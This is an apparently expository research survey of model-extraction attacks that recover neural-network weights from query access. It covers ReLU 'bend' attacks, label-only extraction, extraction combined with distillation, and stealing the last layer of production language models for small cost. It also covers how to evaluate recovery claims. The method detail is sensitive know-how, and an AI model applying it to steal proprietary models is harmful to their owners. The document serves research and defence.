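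Carlini and colleagues align the two networks layer by layer. Their program greedily pairs the teacher's neurons with the copy's, computes one positive scale factor for each pair and applies the inverse factor to the next layer. They then report max |θ − θ̂|, the largest difference between any weight of the teacher and its counterpart in the copy. The matching sometimes fails for copies that are almost equivalent to their teachers, so a large weight error doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions.

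The scale factor must be positive. A neuron with weights −2 and 1 and bias −1 has a total of zero on exactly the same inputs as the teacher's first neuron, but it is on where the teacher's neuron is off. For the inputs 3 and 2, it outputs 0 instead of 5. Papers on extraction therefore distinguish a neuron's signature, which is its incoming weights up to an unknown factor, from its sign. Any similarity score that ignores the sign counts the reversed neuron as a perfect match.

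Small weight errors can still add up to a large output error. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, prove a bound on how errors grow from layer to layer:

U_i = ‖Ŵ_i‖ U_{i−1} + ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ B_{i−1} + ‖b̂_i − b_i‖

U_i is an upper limit on the error leaving layer i, and B_{i−1} is an upper limit on the size of the teacher's activations entering it. W_i and b_i are the teacher's weights and biases, and hats mark the copy's. The norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Carlini and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the middle term.

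A similar step for the output layer gives a limit V on the error in any logit. In deep networks the norms multiply, so V can be too large to guarantee matching labels even when the two models agree on nearly every test input.

### Weights from the bends in the output

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along any straight line through its input space, a graph of the output consists of straight segments, and each bend between them is a point where some neuron switches on or off. Extraction attacks use these bends because the change of slope at each one depends on the weights of the neuron that switches there.

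Suppose a network has a single hidden neuron:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 0.5

At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the neuron's total is zero. The output is flat on the side where the neuron is off, and on the other side its slope is 6 along x₁ and −3 along x₂. The incoming weights must therefore be in the proportion 2 to −1. Since the total is zero at this point, the bias must be 1 on the same scale. In a larger network, every other neuron adds the same slope on both sides of the bend, so its contribution cancels when we subtract the slopes on one side from those on the other.

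The 6 is the product of an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, but 8 and 0.75 would also give 6. This is the scale ambiguity described earlier, and it is harmless. An attacker who mistakes the "off" side for the "on" side gets −6 and 3, and the wrong sign changes the function. Finding the signs is a separate stage of every attack, and often the harder one.

Once the first layer is known, the attacker treats its activations as inputs to the second and repeats the analysis there. This gets harder with depth for two reasons. A neuron that is off outputs zero, so the attacker can't learn the weights attached to it from a bend found while it is off. Errors also grow with each layer, and according to Carlini and colleagues, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. They therefore refine each layer before starting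 the next.

### Results from 2020

Carlini and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones. Jagielski and colleagues' method works on networks with one hidden layer, and a method by Rolnick and Körding can handle two. The weight counts below leave out biases (for the 10-20-20-1 network the paper prints 420, but the layer sizes give 620):

| Layer sizes | Weights | Method | Queries | Largest weight error |
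|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 2^−1.7 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^19.2 | 2^−30.2 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 2^−1.8 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^21.5 | 2^−29.4 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^22 | 2^−12 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^16.0 | 2^−36 |
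| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^25 | failed |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^17.1 | 2^−37 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^17.8 | 2^−27.1 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^18.5 | 2^−39.7 |

For the network with 100,480 weights, the new attack's largest error was 2^−29.4, or about 0.0000000014. The earlier method's was 2^−1.8, or about 0.29, which is 200 million times as large. The new attack needed more queries on this network, about 3.0 million compared with 1.2 million for the earlier method. It saved queries only compared with Rolnick and Körding's method, which used 64 times as many on the smallest network.

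In their own paper, Jagielski and colleagues reported copies that gave the teacher's label on all 10,000 test digits. The two papers tested different networks, so we can't say that any one copy had both perfect label agreement and a weight error of 0.29. A single badly recovered neuron could also produce an error of that size. But an evaluator looking only at labels would have had little reason to prefer the newer attack, even though the table shows that it recovers much more.

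These results depend on generous assumptions. The attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any list of numbers as input, and receives the network's raw output as a single number. The network uses 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and its hidden neurons are all ReLUs. The attack needs this precision because it subtracts nearly equal outputs to find abrupt changes of slope, and rounding would otherwise hide the difference. Carlini and colleagues consider only the ReLU assumption fundamental, since a smooth activation function has no abrupt changes of slope. They acknowledge that adding noise or returning only the top label would easily break the attack as they present it.

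### Deeper networks

Liu and colleagues made the most progress with deep networks. They recovered almost all the effective weights of two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, one trained on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. A weight is effective if it can influence the output somewhere in the tested region, so a weight between two neurons that are never on together doesn't count. In each network, the attack missed about 100 ineffective weights, more than the 64 that connect one hidden layer to the next.

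The attack recovered 99.68% of the effective weights in the digit network. This total is misleading because the first layer has 6,272 of the network's 6,728 weights, so an attack that recovered only that layer would score about 93%. In the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, the attack recovered only 85% to 88%.

Liu and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs for which no missing weight is in use. Coverage of the whole digit network was 74.82%. Unlike a weight count, coverage reflects how often a missing weight matters, and unlike ε, it doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs.

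This kind of attack cannot recover some of the missing weights, because the neuron that feeds them is off at every bend from which the attack could learn them. These weights still affect the output for certain inputs. The digit network had eight such weights in a test that assumed perfect recovery of the earlier layers. Doubling the number of bends in that test raised coverage only from 74.12% to 74.78%.

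The same assumption greatly changes the results for a wider network, with 16 neurons in each of its eight hidden layers. When Liu and colleagues attacked each layer separately, using the true weights of the layers before it, they recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each of the deeper layers. When they ran the attack from start to finish, it stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of 16 signatures, at low precision. Results for separate layers therefore don't show that an attack can recover the whole network.

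### Unknown architecture and other kinds of network

Shen, Chen and colleagues' *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removed the requirement that the attacker know the layer sizes. Their program guesses a layer's width, runs part of the attack and checks for signs of a wrong guess. For example, if the guess is too wide by three, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer all end in exactly three zeros. On a 40-20-10-10-1 network, the statistic measuring those last entries fell by about seven orders of magnitude once the guess exceeded the true width.

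The program found the right architecture for every network they tested, the largest of which had layers of 784, 64, 64 and 10 (54,912 weights). They measured success by the architecture, the largest weight error and an upper bound on the output error. For a 40-50-60-10 network, the largest weight error was 2^−34.79, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and the bound on the output error was 2^−31.53.

The weight errors are more reliable than the output bounds, which Shen and colleagues calculated with Carlini and colleagues' method. The bounds aren't valid if Shen's team used the formula as printed. For three of the networks, Shen's team supplied the correct signs to one of their two versions of the attack. Both versions still need raw outputs and a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

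Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the image. Carlini and colleagues point out that a convolution is equivalent to an ordinary matrix of weights, most of them zeros or repeats, so the theory covers it. But Shen and colleagues still list convolutional layers as future work, and all the networks in these studies are fully connected. Research on activation functions has progressed further. Biswas and colleagues cite an attack by Qi and others (2026) that covers several, including Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero.

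### Extraction from labels alone

Many services return only a label, which is the greatest obstacle in practice. With ten classes, a label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and it changes only at the boundaries between classes. These boundaries bend where a neuron switches on or off, and in 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others published an attack that uses those bends. The attack's running time in theory grows only as a power of the network's size.

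It is less clear how much this attack has recovered in practice. According to Liu and colleagues, no method before theirs had efficiently recovered weights beyond the third hidden layer in any setting. The one exception was the fourth layer of a single network in the label-only study, which was so narrow that the usual difficulties didn't arise.

Biswas and colleagues built on the published code of the label-only attack and found that it uses information that labels don't contain. The code finds class boundaries from the gap between the teacher's logits and from the logits' exact gradients. It uses the teacher's hidden activations to sort the bends by neuron. It also uses the true weights of earlier layers to attack a deeper one, a neuron's true weight vector to set its scale, and true weights to determine signs.

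The code has label-only alternatives for some of these steps, and Biswas and colleagues don't claim that labels are insufficient in principle. But when they removed access to the logit gap on a network with 256 hidden neurons, they recovered only 24 neurons, down from 142. They keep most of this extra access in their own experiments, which they therefore call "assisted extraction".

### Combining extraction with distillation

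*Extraction meets Distillation* combines the two methods to build one copy. The extraction stage finds the directions of as many hidden neurons as it can, where a direction is a neuron's incoming weights up to scale and sign. The program then estimates each neuron's bias from the bends, fits an output layer to the teacher's labels and searches for the combination of signs that gives the highest label agreement. Finally, it holds the recovered directions fixed and trains the remaining parameters on the labels.

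Only part of the finished copy therefore comes from extraction:

| Part of the copy | Where it comes from | Evidence that it matches the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of recovered neurons | Bends, with access to the teacher's internals | Comparison with the true weights |
| Signs of those neurons | An estimate from true weights, then a search using labels | Share of signs that are correct |
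| Biases | An estimate from the bends, then training on labels | Label agreement only |
| Hidden neurons that extraction missed | Training on labels | Label agreement only |
| Output layer | Fitting and training on labels | Label agreement only |

Biswas and colleagues tested eight teachers, four with ReLU and four with Leaky ReLU. Six of them sort artificial clusters of points into classes, and two classify CIFAR-10 photographs with about 51% to 52% accuracy. These are the results for five of the eight:

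| Teacher | Directions recovered | Signs correct | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, 56 hidden neurons, ReLU | 29 of 56 | 35% | 100% |
| Clusters, 256 hidden neurons, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 50% | 100% |
| Clusters, 256 hidden neurons, Leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 50% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 832 hidden neurons, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 53% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 832 hidden neurons, Leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 54% | 58.3% |

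Label agreement is almost useless here as a measure of recovery. One copy agrees with its teacher on every test input although extraction found only 139 of 256 directions. Another has 97% of the directions and agrees on 58% of images. The two CIFAR-10 copies differ by 308 recovered directions, and the ReLU copy has none at all in its two deepest hidden layers, yet their agreement differs by less than two points. (They have different teachers, so the comparison is only rough.)

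The signs are mostly no more accurate than guesses, which would be right about 50% of the time. The percentages are averages over layers. In a later experiment, Biswas and colleagues replaced the sign estimate that uses the teacher's weights with one that doesn't. The share of correct decisions fell from 69% to 46%, but after the remaining stages the copies still agreed with their teachers on an average of 99.66% of inputs.

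Copies with wrong signs can agree so closely with the teacher because the cluster task is easy and fitting the output layer compensates for the errors. Before the program fitted an output layer, the copy of the 256-neuron ReLU teacher agreed with the teacher on 14.34% of inputs. Fitting this layer to the labels raised agreement to 100%, although it did not correct the wrong signs or restore the missing neurons. Many sets of hidden-layer weights would work, because they only have to keep the clusters apart.

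For the Leaky ReLU networks, the program accepted a candidate direction if it was close enough to the teacher's true one. The 807 is therefore the number of correct directions among the candidates the program generated. An attacker without the teacher's weights couldn't apply this test and would have to identify the correct directions by other means. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't report the average similarity of the accepted directions because the selection would inflate it.

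### The distillation baseline

The combined copy has to do better than a distilled one to show that the recovered directions are of any use. Biswas and colleagues trained a distilled copy for each teacher and compared label agreement on ordinary inputs and on random inputs drawn from a wider range:

| Teacher | Ordinary inputs: combined | Ordinary inputs: distilled | Random inputs: combined | Random inputs: distilled |
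|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 56.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Leaky ReLU | 58.3% | 52.9% | 33.8% | 22.5% |
| Clusters, 32 hidden neurons, ReLU | 99.3% | 96.1% | 21.7% | 33.0% |
| Clusters, 256 hidden neurons, Leaky ReLU | 100% | 100% | 28.4% | 37.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the combined copies are ahead by five or six points on ordinary images and by 11 or 12 on random ones. We would expect this pattern if the recovered directions carried information about the teacher, because structure should matter most on inputs that the training data don't cover. The pattern doesn't hold on the cluster tasks, where most scores on ordinary inputs are tied at 100%, and the distilled copy is closer to the teacher on random inputs in two cases.

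The CIFAR-10 advantage doesn't show that extraction beats distillation on equal terms, because the combined copy started from directions that the program found using the teacher's gradients, activations and weights. The reportedly equal label budgets count only the labels used in the later stages. In a separate series of runs on the cluster teachers, the extraction stage alone used between 0.7 and 12 million labels, while the later stages used at most 211,024. Each CIFAR-10 comparison is also based on a single run, and the program used the same test images to decide when to stop training.

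That later series also changed the baseline. Its distilled copy starts from the teacher's true biases and output layer, which no outside attacker would have, so its scores don't measure distillation from labels alone. A reader should check which baseline a given comparison uses.

The paper doesn't measure the distilled copy's weights. One of its scoring scripts gives every distilled copy a structural score of zero, but only because distilled copies have no extraction records. Biswas and colleagues reject that score as evidence and recommend matching the distilled network's neurons to the teacher's by the same method used for the attack's. Until someone does this, we won't know how many of the teacher's directions ordinary training would have found. There is also no independent control, so we can't tell how much of the 50% to 58% agreement comes from learning to classify the photographs.

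### The last layer of a language model

Large language models are far beyond the reach of attacks that reconstruct one neuron at a time. But their last layer has a weakness of its own, which Carlini, Paleka and others exploited in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model with 50,000 tokens and embeddings of 1,024 numbers produces 50,000 logits at each step, and all of them are dot products with the same 1,024 numbers. If we write the logits for many prompts as the columns of a matrix Z, then

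Z = G F

where the rows of G are the unembeddings and the columns of F are the embeddings. However many prompts we collect, the rank of Z (the number of independent columns) can't exceed 1,024. The rank therefore reveals the embedding length, and the columns reveal G up to an invertible matrix A, which is the same ambiguity as in linear equivalence. The unknown A has about a million entries and G has about 51 million, so the outputs determine all but about 2% of what there is to know about G.

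Carlini, Paleka and others recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The models have embedding lengths of 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the embedding length and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, so these results no longer apply to those services. To measure the error in a recovered layer, an evaluator has to find the matrix A that brings it closest to the true layer and report the remaining difference.

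*Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025) adds distillation to this attack. It recovers the last layer from fewer than 10,000 queries to an interface that exposes logits, then trains a small student to supply the rest of the network. The paper reports that a six-layer student reproduced 97.6% of the "hidden-state geometry" of its six-layer teacher, with 7.31% higher perplexity.

Only the last layer of this copy is recovered in the sense used here. The 97.6% measures how similar the activations are, and networks with quite different weights can have similar activations. The perplexity result means the student's loss is about 0.07 nats per token higher than its teacher's. That is evidence of a capable student, but a student with an entirely different last layer could achieve the same loss.

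### Evidence for a claim of recovery

KL divergence and accuracy can't support or refute a claim that the teacher's weights were recovered. The recovered weights of Ada's last layer are correct up to A, but the layer has no accuracy because it can't make predictions on its own. Anyone claiming recovery therefore has to state which parts were recovered and give their weight error after matching, with the signs included. They should report the error for each layer separately, since a large first layer can hide failures in the deeper ones. For neurons that training filled in, they should claim no more than they would for any distilled copy.

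A baseline matters more when the error is larger. Ordinary training could not plausibly produce a copy whose weights match the teacher's to within 10⁻⁹. A claim that the directions are only similar is much weaker, because networks that learn the same task from the same data may develop similar neurons. The evaluator then needs to use the same program to match the neurons of a distilled copy and an independent control with the teacher's, and report how many of them would also count as recovered.

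The evaluator must also check what information the attack used. If the attack reads the teacher's weights to choose among candidates or fix their signs, part of the match comes from the weights it was supposed to recover. The attack could recover Liu and colleagues' 16-neuron network layer by layer but not from start to finish, which shows how much such help can matter.

Someone without access to the teacher's weights can still test whether an attack has recovered them, provided the teacher returns raw outputs. Each recovered neuron defines a surface in the input space along which the teacher's output should bend. To refine their weights, Carlini and colleagues compute from the copy where a neuron should switch on, then look for the teacher's actual bend nearby. An evaluator could do the same at points the attack never used, and repeat the test with a distilled copy. If the teacher's output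 bends at the locations computed from the attack's copy but not at those computed from the distilled copy, the attack has recovered information about the teacher's hidden neurons that neither label agreement nor KL divergence would reveal.
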